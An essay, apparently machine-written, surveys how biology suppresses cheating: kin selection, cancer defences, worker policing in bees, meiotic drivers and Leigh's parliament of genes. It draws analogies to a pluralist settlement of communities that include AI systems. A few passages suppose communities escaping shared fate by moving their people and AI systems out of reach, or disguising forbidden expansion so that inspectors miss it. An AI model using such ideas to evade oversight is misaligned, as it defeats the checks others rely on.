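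The biologist E. O. Wilson had proposed that insects formed colonies because group life benefited them directly, and that close kinship was a consequence. In Scientific American's *Monogamy and the Queen Bee*, he objected that the new analysis left out many lineages that never became social, and that multiple mating has explanations unrelated to kinship. The first objection has some force. If most solitary bees and wasps also mated once, monogamy might be necessary for colonies to evolve but could not explain why only some lineages formed them. The comparison also could not determine whether monogamy came before sociality or evolved alongside it.

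Colonies survived a later fall in relatedness once their workers had lost the ability to reproduce independently, so close kinship seems to matter most while members can still leave.

### Cancer as a failure within one lifetime

A bottleneck resets the competition among cells only once per generation. Between resets, a lineage of cells can acquire mutations that free it from the body's controls, which is how cancer begins. *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* (Dujon, Biro and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that this takes one to ten key mutations in humans, depending on the type of cancer, and about four in dogs.

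Cancer cells cheat in several ways. They divide without the signals that healthy cells need, and they survive damage that would normally make a cell destroy itself. They take more than their share of oxygen and nutrients, partly by causing new blood vessels to grow towards them. Many stop doing the work of the tissue they came from. Some break down the material between cells, which helps them invade other organs.

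The body has defences against each of these. One is programmed cell death, in which a damaged cell kills itself. This often depends on *TP53*, a tumour suppressor gene, meaning one that restrains growth or removes dangerous cells. Elephants have about 20 copies of *TP53*, and the extra copies strengthen the response to DNA damage, according to *Mechanistic Insights into Wildlife Cancer and Conservation Strategies*. Rodents weighing more than 10 kilograms shut down telomerase, the enzyme that rebuilds the ends of chromosomes, in most of their tissues. Without it, a cell can divide only a limited number of times.

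Other defences depend on a cell's surroundings. Immune cells kill some abnormal cells before they form a tumour. Tissue structure confines others. The lining of the intestine, for instance, sheds most of its cells within days, so a mutant cell there usually leaves the body before it can do damage. In naked mole rats, cells are unusually quick to stop dividing when they touch their neighbours. Bowhead whales instead rely heavily on preventing mutations. *Insights into a long life without cancer* (Paniagua and Joyce, 2026) links the whales' long lives and low cancer risk to exceptionally good DNA repair.

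These defences use energy and have other drawbacks. Programmed death removes cells that a tissue may need, limits on division reduce the capacity for healing, and an immune system that attacks more readily may also attack healthy tissue. Dujon and colleagues add that selection for cancer defences weakens with age, because a tumour that appears after an animal has finished breeding has little effect on how many offspring it leaves. Evolution has therefore produced bodies that usually suppress cheaters long enough to reproduce, but a settlement meant to last indefinitely would have to keep suppressing them.

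### Whether large animals get less cancer than expected

If every cell had the same chance of becoming cancerous, large animals would get far more cancer than small ones. The epidemiologist Richard Peto observed in the 1970s that humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, yet do not get vastly more cancer. Biologists call this Peto's paradox. The paradox matters for any growing collective because more members mean more potential cheaters.

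*No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* (Butler, Baker and colleagues, 2025) examined tumour records from 263 species of amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. Larger species had more cancer, but among birds and mammals of the same size, those whose ancestors had changed size rapidly had less. The researchers took this as a sign that better control of cell growth had evolved along with large bodies. They estimated that the Asian elephant gets about as much cancer as they would expect in an animal a tenth of its size.

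Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) replied in *Paradoxical indeed* that this confirmed the paradox, because Peto had never claimed that size has no effect on cancer risk, only that the effect is much smaller than the number of cells would predict. They also objected that a measure of how fast size evolved does not distinguish lineages that shrank from those that grew.

Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, quantifies the first point. In Butler and colleagues' data, the share of animals with cancer rises from about 2.5 to about 7 per cent while body mass increases roughly 3,000-fold. If a species in which 2.5 per cent of animals get cancer grew 3,000 times larger and its cells became no safer, an animal's chance of escaping cancer would be 0.975 to the power of 3,000, which is practically zero.

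How much cancer rises with body size is still uncertain. Dujon and colleagues reanalysed seven datasets and found that malignant tumours increased with body mass in one set of mammals but not in another, while deaths from cancer decreased slightly with mass in a third. Many species had only a few dozen autopsies, and some trends stopped being significant when the team shuffled the numbers of autopsies among species. The animals also came from zoos, where large species may receive better care and diet and exercise differ from those in the wild. Dujon and colleagues concluded that the data could neither confirm nor refute Peto's paradox, although they expect large species to get less cancer than would be predicted from their number of cells.

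Evidence from mutations and dogs supports that expectation. *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* cites a 40,000-fold range in body mass among mammals but only a threefold range in the number of mutations their cells carry. *From mice to humans* describes a study of 16 mammal species in which longer-lived species accumulated mutations more slowly, so lifetime totals were similar. Among dog breeds, by contrast, deaths from cancer increase with size. Breeders produced large dogs quickly, so stronger defences may not have had time to evolve.

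Both sides in the dispute over Peto's paradox accept that large species have evolved better defences against cancer. Selection among bodies produced these defences over many generations, as animals with weaker ones left fewer offspring. A single settlement that expanded would not have gone through this selection, so its members would have to anticipate the extra risk that comes with size themselves.

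### Cancers that leave their hosts

A tumour normally dies with the body, however well it competes with healthy tissue. A few cancers escape this limit by spreading to other animals. One passes between dogs when they mate, another between Tasmanian devils when they bite each other's faces, and others between shellfish of several kinds, probably through seawater. In each case the tumour cells themselves move to the new host and keep dividing there. They descend from a different animal, often one that died long ago.

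*Autogenic transitions in individuality* treats these cancers as Darwinian populations in their own right, because they accumulate mutations and undergo natural selection over many generations. The cheaters in the *Pseudomonas* experiment also outlived their mats, but they persisted only if their descendants built another mat, so their success still depended on making collectives that worked. A transmissible tumour needs hosts, but other animals produce them, and once it has spread it can survive the death of any one host.

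A community could similarly escape a shared fate if it became able to move its people and AI systems somewhere the others couldn't reach. If the settlement then collapsed, the community would suffer little harm.

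## Policing by other members

When shared fate doesn't restrain a cheater, other members of the collective may do so. The best-known example is the honeybee. Nearly all the bees in a hive are workers, the daughters of a single queen. Workers cannot mate, but they have functional ovaries. Since an unfertilised egg can develop into a male, any worker could have sons, but very few do. Ratnieks and Visscher's 1989 paper, *Worker policing in the honeybee*, puts the share of males that are workers' sons at about one in a thousand.

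### Why workers remove each other's eggs

The explanation starts with a worker's relatedness to a male, which here means the share of her genes that he also carries through common descent.

- Her own son develops from an egg that contains half her genes, so the value is 0.5.
- Her brother, a son of the queen, has no father. Half of the worker's genes came from her own father, and her brother has none of those. The other half came from the queen, and he has an even chance of carrying each one. The value is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
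- Her nephew, another worker's son, carries half his mother's genes, so the value is half the worker's relatedness to that sister. The sisters share 0.25 through the queen. If they have the same father they share another 0.5, because a male bee has only one set of chromosomes and puts all of it into every sperm. When the queen has mated with k equally successful males, two workers have the same father with a probability of 1/k. Their relatedness is then 1/4 + 1/(2k) on average, and relatedness to a nephew is 1/8 + 1/(4k).

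| Queen's effective number of mates (k) | Own son | Brother | Nephew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

If the queen has more than two mates, a worker passes on more of her genes when the colony raises the queen's sons than when it raises other workers' sons. She therefore gains by eating another worker's egg if one of the queen's replaces it. She would gain even more from having a son of her own. Each worker does best by laying eggs and removing other workers' eggs, but when they all remove each other's eggs, hardly any worker has a son.

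Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males, so Ratnieks and Visscher expected to find policing among honeybees. They gave colonies with a queen both worker-laid and queen-laid male eggs, and the workers discriminated strongly against the worker-laid ones. Other biologists later suggested that the workers were only removing eggs that would never hatch. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, reject this explanation because workers leave dead queen-laid eggs alone and because colonies without a queen raise many males from workers' eggs.

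Policing in a honeybee hive enforces the queen's near-monopoly on reproduction, not equal rights among workers. Ratnieks and Wenseleers observe that coercion typically promotes inequality in insect societies, while among people and between species it often promotes fairness. Honeybees can show how well mutual policing suppresses competition, but a pluralist settlement would have to use it for a different purpose.

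### How much cheating policing prevents

If every worker laid eggs and none worked, the colony would die, so some would refrain even without police. Ratnieks and Wenseleers give a formula for how many would not. Suppose that e workers lay eggs and w workers do the colony's work. If one more worker starts laying, her sons replace about 1/e of the males, and the colony loses about 1/w of its output. She gains by laying when

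(s − m)/e > (f + m)/w

Here s is her relatedness to her own sons, f her relatedness to her sisters and m her relatedness to the average male the colony raises. The two sides are equal when the share of workers that lay eggs, e/(e + w), is (s − m)/(s + f).

In a large colony without policing, most males would be workers' sons. Weighting the values by how much males then contribute to later generations makes s equal to 1 and m equal to f, so the share of laying workers becomes (1 − f)/(1 + f). This share is 14 per cent when the queen has one mate (f = 0.75), 33 per cent when she has two (f = 0.5) and 54 per cent when she has ten (f = 0.3). If kinship alone determined the share, more than half of honeybee workers would lay eggs, but in colonies with a queen, between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent do.

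Colonies that lose their queen give some idea of how workers behave without policing. The workers stop removing eggs and raise a last batch of males before the colony dies out. About 40 per cent of honeybee workers lay eggs at this stage, fairly close to the predicted 54 per cent. The comparison may exaggerate the effect of policing, though, since workers in a dying colony have less to lose by neglecting its work.

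*Enforced altruism in insect societies* (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2006) compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp. Fewer workers laid eggs in species whose colonies killed a larger share of worker-laid eggs. Closely related workers were less likely to lay eggs in queenless colonies, as kin selection predicts, but more likely to in colonies with a queen, probably because close relatives police each other less. This fits Frank's model, in which less related groups have more to gain from policing. Ten species is a small sample, but kinship alone would not easily explain the difference between colonies with and without a queen.

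Female larvae also compete to become queens. Honeybee workers settle this by controlling how much each larva eats, and only about 1 larva in 10,000 becomes a queen. Stingless bees of the genus *Melipona* raise queens and workers in identical closed cells, where adult workers cannot control a larva's development. Up to 20 per cent of *Melipona* females become queens, about what kinship theory predicts if larvae choose for themselves. A colony needs only one or two new queens a year, and the workers kill the rest. The colony still loses the labour they would have contributed as workers, so controlling a resource that cheaters need can be much less wasteful than dealing with them afterwards.

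### Punishment and acquiescence

When other workers eat a worker's egg, she is unharmed but loses what she would have gained from it. Suppose her egg would replace one of the queen's. If it survives, she exchanges a brother for a son and gains 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. If other workers eat 99 of every 100 such eggs, her average gain falls to 0.0025, but she still loses the full value of the work she neglects in order to lay. Selection then favours workers that don't lay. *When Resistance Is Useless*, a 2004 paper by Wenseleers and colleagues, calls this restraint "acquiescence".

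Members can instead punish the cheater directly. When a worker of the queenless ant *Dinoponera quadriceps* tries to overthrow the breeding female, other workers seize the challenger and hold her spread-eagled, which ends the attempt. In some related ants, workers attack egg-layers, whose ovaries may then shrink.

Punishment can change an animal's behaviour within its lifetime, but egg-eating leads workers to acquiesce only over many generations, as selection adjusts the number that lay. Communities could acquiesce much faster because they can foresee that others will take back whatever they seize, though they would have to expect this nearly every time. If workers removed only half of the eggs in the example, the average gain from laying would still be 0.125, and laying might be worth the work that the layers neglect.

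### Sanctions between species

Honeybee police are sisters or half-sisters of the workers they police, but policing also works between unrelated partners. Legumes such as peas and beans house bacteria called rhizobia in small root swellings called nodules. The bacteria convert nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them in return. A strain that accepted the food without supplying nitrogen would be a cheater. Ratnieks and Wenseleers cite a 2003 experiment by Kiers and colleagues on soybeans with divided roots, which showed that the plants sanction such bacteria by sending fewer resources to their nodules. The plant benefits directly because it can give those resources to better partners, so the sanctions can evolve without relatedness.

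*Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* (Ågren, Davies and Foster, 2019) describes a similar arrangement between figs and the wasps that pollinate them. A wasp lays her eggs inside a fig. If she hasn't pollinated it, the tree may drop the fruit, which kills her larvae. In fig species that drop unpollinated fruit most readily, more of the wasps pollinate. The pattern resembles the one Wenseleers and Ratnieks found in insect colonies, where stricter policing went with fewer egg-laying workers.

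Ågren and colleagues' most encouraging example for unrelated communities is the bobtail squid, which keeps luminous bacteria in a special organ and uses their light to hunt and hide. Each young squid collects its bacteria from outside rather than inheriting them from its parents. The squid admits the right species and produces enzymes that harm bacteria that don't produce light. This removes nearly all selfish behaviour, and they conclude that enforcement alone can make an alliance as cooperative as a single organism.

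However, the squid and the soybean are far more powerful than the bacteria they control, and Ågren and colleagues expect such differences in power to make enforcement easier. A settlement in which one community had this much control over the rest would be close to the single world authority it was supposed to avoid. Honeybees do not depend on one strong enforcer, because any of thousands of workers may eat the eggs that another worker lays. Smaller partners can also enforce cooperation if they can switch to another partner. Reef fish let cleaner fish eat parasites from their skin, and a cleaner that bites healthy tissue may lose the client to another cleaner. Clients also chase such cleaners, which then bite less. Communities could likewise stop trading with one that broke the rules, but they would still share a planet with it.

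### Policing without obedience

A worker bee cannot stop others from eating her eggs by refusing to recognise their authority. Other cheaters can ignore the police, as in the plasmid model of Kentzoglanakis and colleagues. Plasmids are the small loops of DNA inside bacteria that produce a shared inhibitor to slow each other's copying, and the model gives each plasmid three traits that can evolve:

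- how fast it would copy itself without any inhibitor;
- how much inhibitor it makes, which is its contribution to policing;
- how strongly it responds to the inhibitor, which is its obedience.

Plasmids often carry genes that help their host, for instance by making it resistant to antibiotics, but each copy uses some of the cell's resources. A cell therefore grows fastest with an intermediate number of plasmids. Plasmids produce an inhibitor that slows their own copying. It breaks down quickly, so its concentration rises and falls with the number of plasmids currently in the cell. This keeps their number near a stable level, because copying slows when there are too many and speeds up when there are too few.

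Kentzoglanakis and colleagues found that without the inhibitor, the number of plasmids is stable only in a very narrow range of copying rates. Within that range, faster copying makes the host cell grow faster, right up to the point at which the plasmids multiply out of control. Selection among cells would thus push the copying rate toward that point. With the inhibitor and plasmids that respond to it, the best copying rate is no longer at that point, so a small increase above the best rate slows the cell's growth but doesn't make the plasmids multiply out of control.

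Policing (producing an inhibitor) and obedience (responding to it) are useful only together. Selection within the cell still works against obedience, because an obedient plasmid slows only itself.

Only selection among cells maintains obedience. According to the paper, this selection prevails only if few plasmids move between cells, each new cell gets its plasmids from very few parent cells, and cells far outnumber the plasmids in each cell. A single worldwide settlement would contain many communities and have no rivals, so it would fail the last condition. Its members would need some other reason to obey, such as penalties that a disobedient community could not ignore.

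### Enforcement or relatedness

Ågren and colleagues give policing more importance than most biologists do. They define enforcement as any action that evolved partly because it curbs selfishness among cooperating partners, and they call it central to cooperation at every level of life. They argue that kinship cannot explain why unrelated partners cooperate, whereas some kind of enforcement is found among genes, cells, insects, people and partners of different species. They also modelled several such systems, and enforcement evolved under some conditions in each.

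Engelhardt and Taborsky (2020), in *Broad definitions of enforcement are unhelpful for understanding evolutionary mechanisms of cooperation*, objected that the word "enforcement" was being used too broadly. Ågren, Davies and Foster (2020) rejected the objection and noted that their critics accepted the main argument. But the definition does group together very different things. It includes a bumblebee that stops visiting flowers with too little nectar and a damaged cell that kills itself, and neither is much like mutual policing in a hive.

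West and colleagues instead emphasise how groups form, and think repression of competition was less important at many key points. Boomsma's more recent work, summarised in Bourke's *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (2023), takes a similar position. If a lifelong pair founds the colony, a daughter is as closely related to her siblings as to her own offspring. Boomsma infers that there is no conflict to resolve when sterile workers first evolve, and that policing affects only how colonies develop afterwards. Bourke accepts this reasoning for cells that descend from a single cell, but not for insect families. He argues that family members were in conflict from the start, especially over which of them would replace the founding queen.

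The evidence from insects favours relatedness as the explanation for how colonies began. Colonies seem to have evolved in families whose queens mated only once, and even Ratnieks and Wenseleers, who stress coercion, find little evidence that parents forced the first workers to help. Enforcement explains more about why so few workers reproduce in colonies today. If relatedness of 0.3 were the only restraint, half of all honeybee workers would lay eggs. Far fewer do, and policing accounts for most of the difference.

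It is less clear whether relatedness explains in which species workers police each other. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, examined 50 species of ants, bees and wasps and found no significant link between the family structure of colonies and the share of males that were workers' sons. In 43 of the species, workers were more closely related to each other's sons than to the queen's, so kinship gave them no reason to police. Workers still produced less than a tenth of the males in 30 of those 43. Among European hornets, for example, the queen mates once, yet workers remove each other's eggs. Hammond and Keller suggest that workers police because unrestrained egg-laying would make the colony less productive.

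Wenseleers and Ratnieks later analysed more than 100 species and did find the link. Worker policing was more common where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. In those species 0.14 per cent of adult males were workers' sons, against 14 per cent in the others. Even 14 per cent is low for species in which kinship favours workers' sons, so something else must also limit workers' reproduction. Differences among bumblebees also remain unexplained. Bumblebee queens typically mate once, and in the well-studied *Bombus terrestris* the queen produces most of the males, but *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae* reports that workers produce most of them in that species.

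The Cape honeybee of South Africa is a useful test of whether relatedness alone explains policing. Its workers can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into females nearly identical to themselves. A worker is therefore about as closely related to another worker's daughter as to that worker, and on average she is just as closely related to a new daughter of the queen, so she gains nothing in relatedness by replacing a worker's daughter with a queen's. Cape workers still remove worker-laid eggs, which suggests that policing benefits the colony as a whole.

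Ågren and colleagues see enforcement as only partly a rival to kin selection, because policing must also evolve, and it often does so because it helps relatives. In their model of the earliest genomes, sharing a cell was not enough for selection to favor genes that cooperated, but it was enough to favor genes that suppressed uncooperative ones. Similarly, communities that share a planet might care too little about their common future to limit their own expansion, but enough to help limit everyone else's.

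### How policing fails

Brandvain and Wade showed that policing is vulnerable to free-riders when it lowers the fitness of those who do it. Many insects avoid this problem because the individuals that police benefit directly. A queen is twice as closely related to her own sons as to her daughters' sons, so she gains by eating her daughters' eggs. Queens of the Asian paper wasp *Polistes chinensis* eat up to 70 per cent of them. In some species, the workers that remove other workers' eggs also lay their own.

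Biologists have called such workers corrupt police. They make the colony more orderly while increasing their own share of its offspring. In Brandvain and Wade's model, highly competitive members are as likely as others to police, so willingness to enforce the rules is not evidence of restraint. A settlement that relied on its most eager enforcers could end up with communities that suppressed their rivals' expansion to make room for their own.

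Police can also make mistakes because a violation has become familiar. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* describes an experiment with groups of worker ants that had no queen. At the start, 4 per cent of worker-laid eggs survived for 24 hours. After nine weeks of regularly receiving worker-laid eggs, the ants had largely stopped removing these forbidden eggs, and 76.7 per cent survived. Survival rose only to 24 per cent in groups that had received queen-laid eggs and to 17.9 per cent in groups that had received none. If enforcers in a settlement learned what was normal from the behaviour around them, a community could begin with small violations and gradually enlarge them.

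Cheaters can avoid policing in several ways. In the stingless bee *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, some larvae in the small cells meant for workers develop into dwarf queens. These make up 86 per cent of the queens that colonies raise but head only 22 per cent of colonies. Workers of two Asian honeybee species lay eggs in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen and stopped policing. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill the queen that eats their eggs.

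Cape honeybee workers have gone furthest in evading policing. Some enter colonies of a neighbouring subspecies, *Apis mellifera scutellata*, and lay eggs that the resident workers fail to remove, possibly because the eggs chemically resemble a queen's. The eggs accumulate, several to a cell, and develop into more egg-laying females instead of males. Because these females are nearly identical to their mothers, the invaders form a clone that spreads from colony to colony, much as a transmissible cancer spreads from one animal to another. Ågren and colleagues note that egg-laying worker lineages that escape policing can make colonies collapse and devastate whole apiaries. The resident workers still remove eggs laid by their own sisters, but their policing depends on a chemical signal that outsiders may be able to imitate. Inspectors in a settlement could be deceived in the same way if a community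 made forbidden expansion look like permitted growth.

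## Fair allocation inside the genome

Police have to recognise a violation before they can stop it, and cheaters such as the Cape honeybee exploit this. Competition can also end without police if each unit receives a share that it cannot enlarge. In Frank's model, members with fixed shares stop competing even when they are almost unrelated. The genes in an animal or plant usually have fixed shares.

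### Fair meiosis

Most cells in an animal carry two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent. Meiosis, the type of cell division that produces eggs and sperm, puts only one chromosome from each pair into an egg or sperm. The selection is normally random, so each copy of a gene has a 50 per cent chance of ending up in a given egg or sperm.

Suppose a male mouse fathers 10 offspring. On average, each of his two copies of a gene ends up in 5 of them. If something helps him father 12, each copy ends up in 6 on average. As long as meiosis is fair, the two rival copies both gain mainly by helping the whole organism. Okasha (2012), in *Social justice, genomic justice, and the veil of ignorance*, credits the biologist Egbert Leigh with first stressing this point, in 1971, and adds that cohesive organisms arguably could not exist without fair meiosis.

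A driving gene, or driver, gets into more than half of its carrier's offspring. If a male mouse has 10 offspring and the driver has a 90 per cent share, an average of 9 inherit it and 1 inherits the other version of the gene. The driver can gain even if it harms him badly. If it reduced his offspring from 10 to 6, an average of 5.4 would carry it, still more than the 5 expected with fair meiosis and no harm. At that share, it stops gaining only when he loses about 44 per cent of his offspring.

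### Two drivers in nature

The *t* haplotype is a block of linked genes that takes up about a third of chromosome 17 in some house mice. A male with one copy makes equal numbers of sperm with and without it, but the haplotype disables the tails of the sperm that lack it. Manser, Lindholm and colleagues (2011), in *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*, studied mice in a barn near Zurich, where males with one copy passed it to as many as 90 per cent of their offspring. Other studies have measured up to 99 per cent. Females with one copy pass it on fairly, to about half of their offspring. In the barn population, embryos with two copies die.

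The table follows one generation in which 10 per cent of each sex carry one copy and mate at random.

| | Fair meiosis | 90% share in males |
|---|---|---|
| Sperm with *t* | 5% | 9% |
| Eggs with *t* | 5% | 5% |
| Embryos with two copies, which die | 0.25% | 0.45% |
| Embryos with one copy | 9.5% | 13.1% |
| Carriers among the survivors | 9.5% | 13.2% |

More embryos die as carriers become common, so the *t* haplotype should stop spreading before every mouse has it. If carrier males pass it to 90 per cent of their embryos, carriers would level off at two-thirds of the population, and a fifth of all embryos would die. *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* found that litters shrank from about seven pups to four when both parents were carriers.

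*Segregation Distorter* (*SD*) is a driver in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* that kills sperm whose chromosome carries many repeats of a particular DNA sequence. In a 2025 preprint, *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, Chang, Handler and colleagues tested an *SD* chromosome that passed to all of a male's offspring when unsuppressed. Males with *SD* had an average of 104 offspring, while those that also had a strong suppressor had 225. *SD*'s fair share of 225 would be about 112, so killing rival sperm gained it no extra offspring in this experiment. It may gain more in the wild if males there produce more sperm than they need.

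Drivers have evolved many times. *Distinct spermiogenic phenotypes underlie sperm elimination* counts 19 independent drivers that act in males among *Drosophila* species alone. The true number may be higher, because a driver that does little harm can spread to every individual, leaving no competing copy by which to detect it.

### The parliament of genes

Leigh explained why drivers don't ruin most organisms. A gene on another chromosome has the same chance of reaching each offspring whether or not that offspring inherits the driver, so it gains nothing from the driver's larger share but loses when the driver leaves the organism with fewer offspring. Nearly all the other genes are in this position, so a mutation that suppresses the driver can arise in many places and spread. Leigh called all the genes together a "parliament of genes" and this majority within it the "commonwealth".

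Genes near the driver on the same chromosome are an exception, because they tend to enter the same sperm and benefit from the driver's larger share. Some strengthen the driver. Paired chromosomes normally exchange segments during meiosis, which would separate the driver from the genes that strengthen it. Navarro-Dominguez, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Epistatic selection on a selfish Segregation Distorter supergene*, point out that selection therefore favours changes that block the exchange. Both the *t* haplotype and *SD* chromosomes have inverted segments that do this.

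Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, turned Leigh's argument into a model. They considered genes that spread by distorting a trait of the organism, such as the proportion of daughters among its offspring. The model has three quantities:

- b, the distorter's advantage in transmission. It enters a fraction (1 + b)/2 of the offspring, so a 90 per cent share means that b = 0.8.
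- h, the fraction of its offspring that an organism loses because of the distortion.
- s, the fraction it loses by making a suppressor that switches the distorter off.

The distorter spreads when h < b(1 − h). With b = 0.8, h must be below 0.44, the same limit as for the male mouse. Once every organism has the distorter, those without the suppressor have 1 − h times the normal number of offspring and those with it have 1 − s times, so the suppressor spreads when s < h.

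A weak distorter escapes suppression because suppressing it would do more harm than tolerating it. In one of Scott and West's examples, suppression reduces the number of offspring by 15 per cent, and a distorter can be passed to about 63 per cent of offspring before a suppressor spreads. They expect the real reduction to be much smaller, because silencing a single gene takes few of a cell's resources. If so, a distorter that escaped would do little damage.

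Weak distorters also tend to evolve into stronger ones, because a mutant that distorts the trait more gets into more offspring and replaces the original. This continues until the harm exceeds s and a suppressor spreads. In the model, the distorter then disappears.

New distorters keep appearing, so Scott and West also calculated how much distortion would remain on average over long periods. If each gene is equally likely to produce a distorter or a suppressor, the average is roughly the full strength of a distorter multiplied by f/(1 − f), where f is the fraction of genes that gain from the distortion. They estimate that in human females about 4 per cent of genes would gain from a bias towards daughters, which would leave about 4 per cent of the full distortion. If half the genes gained, all of the distortion would remain under this formula. The total number of genes makes no difference.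 If the same held for a pluralist settlement, the proportion of communities that stood to gain from breaking a rule would matter more than the total number of communities.

The evidence from sex ratios fits the model well. In several fruit fly species, a driver on the X chromosome kills sperm that carry a Y, so males with the driver have mostly daughters. Scott and West report that biologists have found suppressors in most species with such a driver, both on the Y and on chromosomes that play no part in determining sex. Across wild populations of *Drosophila simulans*, suppression is stronger where the driver is stronger. Crosses between species can produce unequal sex ratios by separating a hidden driver from its suppressor. Suppressors can spread quickly, and one became universal in about five generations.

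*SD* falls outside the model because it spreads by killing rival sperm and doesn't need to distort a trait, but it still supports Leigh's broader argument. In wild populations, fewer than 10 per cent of the relevant chromosomes carry *SD*. Chang and colleagues found signs of suppression in 74 of 88 susceptible strains from North Carolina, though their abstract gives the count as 52 of 90. Suppressors are also common in Texas populations that lack *SD*, so some may have spread for other reasons.

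The *t* haplotype is harder to reconcile with the parliament of genes. It has probably existed for 1.5 to 2 million years, yet suppressors seem to be rare in wild mice. It makes up only 5 to 15 per cent of chromosome copies in the wild, compared with the 33 per cent predicted for a driver with a 90 per cent share, so something else must be holding it back. Manser and colleagues watched it decline in their barn over five and a half years and suggested that this was because females often mate with several males. A male that has disabled half his own sperm is at a disadvantage when they compete with another male's.

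In the model, the smaller number of working sperm would reduce carriers by only about 20 per cent, even if every female mated twice. The reduction would be larger only if the remaining sperm also competed less well. Two earlier studies suggest that they do, because carriers fathered about a fifth of the pups in mixed litters, but the studies covered only 11 litters in total.

### Inheritance from one parent

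Mitochondria have their own small genome and multiply inside the cell, so fair meiosis does not govern them. If both parents supplied mitochondria, each offspring would begin with two unrelated lineages, and the one that copied itself faster could take over even if it supplied less energy. Something like this happens in baker's yeast, where both parents contribute mitochondria. Some mitochondrial genomes that have lost the genes for using oxygen still displace healthy ones in most of the offspring.

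In most animals and plants, only the mother passes on mitochondria. Sperm carry a few, but the egg usually destroys them. This division is unequal, but it prevents the father's mitochondria from gaining a larger share by copying themselves faster. Mutations still cause some competition among the mother's own mitochondria.

In plants that produce both seeds and pollen, this rule can favour mitochondrial mutations that reduce the transmission of nuclear genes. Suppose a plant makes 100 seeds and its pollen fertilises another 100 on other plants. Its mitochondria enter only its own 100 seeds. Each copy of a nuclear gene enters half of all 200, also 100. Now suppose a mitochondrial mutation stops the plant from making pollen, and the saved resources produce 10 more seeds. The mitochondria then enter 110 seeds, but each nuclear copy enters only 55.

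Mitochondria have made plants male-sterile in this way in many species, including maize, sunflowers and wild thyme. Selection then favours nuclear genes that restore the pollen, much as it favours suppressors of a driver. One-parent inheritance thus prevents conflict between two lineages of mitochondria but creates conflict between mitochondria and the nucleus. A rule for dividing resources among communities could similarly leave one of them with no stake in something the others need.

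### The veil of ignorance

The philosopher John Rawls asked what kind of society people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which member of it they would be. He argued that they would make the worst-off as well off as possible. The economist John Harsanyi, who had used the same idea in the 1950s, gave the chooser an equal chance of becoming each person and argued that the chooser would instead prefer the society with the highest average well-being.

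Okasha argues that fair meiosis resembles Harsanyi's version. Suppose one way of developing gives the male mouse 10 offspring and another gives him 6. With fair meiosis, each copy of a gene is passed to an average of 5 offspring in the first case and 3 in the second, so selection on both copies favours the first. If the second way also let one copy drive, that copy would be passed to an average of 5.4 offspring and the other to 0.6, so the two copies would no longer benefit from the same way of developing.

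The biological argument is stronger than Harsanyi's in one respect. Critics, including the economist Amartya Sen, object that Harsanyi's utilities only represent people's preferences, so they give no clear way to compare one person's well-being with another's. Okasha argues that the biological version escapes this objection. Biologists can count the offspring that carry each gene and compare the numbers directly.

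The comparison is loose where it suggests choice, because genes can't know or agree to anything. Their equal odds come from how cells divide. Queller, quoted in Washington University in St. Louis' *Ignorance is sometimes bliss* (2013), says that organisms sometimes arrive at something like a social contract, but not consciously.

Queller and Strassmann extended the comparison well beyond meiosis in *The veil of ignorance can favour biological cooperation* (2013). They distinguish ignorance of relatedness from ignorance of one's role or pay-off. Honeybee workers, for example, cannot tell full sisters from half-sisters, because the chemicals they use to recognise one another rub off and mix into a common colony odour, so they don't waste time trying to make a full sister the next queen. A starving slime mould amoeba may be ignorant of its role, joining a group without being able to detect whether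 it will become a spore or die in the stalk.

Conflict between genes can return when information about their parental origin becomes available. In mice, some genes carry a chemical mark that shows which parent they came from. A litter may have several fathers, so genes from the father can gain if a pup takes more from its mother at the expense of the other pups, while genes from the mother gain if all her pups survive. Washington University in St. Louis reports that many marked genes affect growth and metabolism, where this conflict would be expected.

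Ignorance of relatedness can raise cooperation, lower it or leave it unchanged. Faria and Gardner (2020), in *Does kin discrimination promote cooperation?*, modelled a population in which half the groups had a relatedness of 0.2 and half had 0.8. Under Frank's original rule for dividing a group's output, members cooperated equally on average whether or not they could detect relatedness. When cooperating more than others reduced a member's share less steeply than under Frank's rule, ignorance raised average cooperation from 61 to 67 per cent of the maximum. When it reduced the share more steeply, ignorance lowered average cooperation from 39 to 33 per cent. Ignorance is therefore more certain to help in fair meiosis, where it removes the means of competing, than among animals that cannot recognise their relatives but can still compete.

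Ignorance can still make treatment more equal. *A veil of ignorance can promote fairness in a mammal society* describes an experiment on banded mongooses, whose females give birth at the same time, so adults don't know which pups are whose. The researchers gave extra food to half the mothers in each group, and the adults' care then reduced inequality among the pups, as a model based on Rawls predicted. But ignorance can also enable exploitation. Slave-making ants steal pupae from other nests, and the stolen ants learn the odour of their captors' colony and work for it as if it were their own.

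In Rawls's and Harsanyi's thought experiments, people choose the rules before they learn their places in society, and genes face a new draw in every generation. But existing communities have some idea of how strong they are, so the strongest would need another reason to accept equal odds.

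## When suppressed competition makes a new individual

Shared fate, policing and fair allocation can each stop the members of a collective from competing, but that does not necessarily make the collective a new individual. According to *Individuality Through Ecology* (Bourrat, Takacs and colleagues, 2024), an individual that can evolve by natural selection is separate from others of its kind, reproduces, and has offspring that resemble it. A honeybee colony meets all three conditions. A pluralist settlement might end conquest among its communities but never reproduce, in which case it would not be an individual in this sense.

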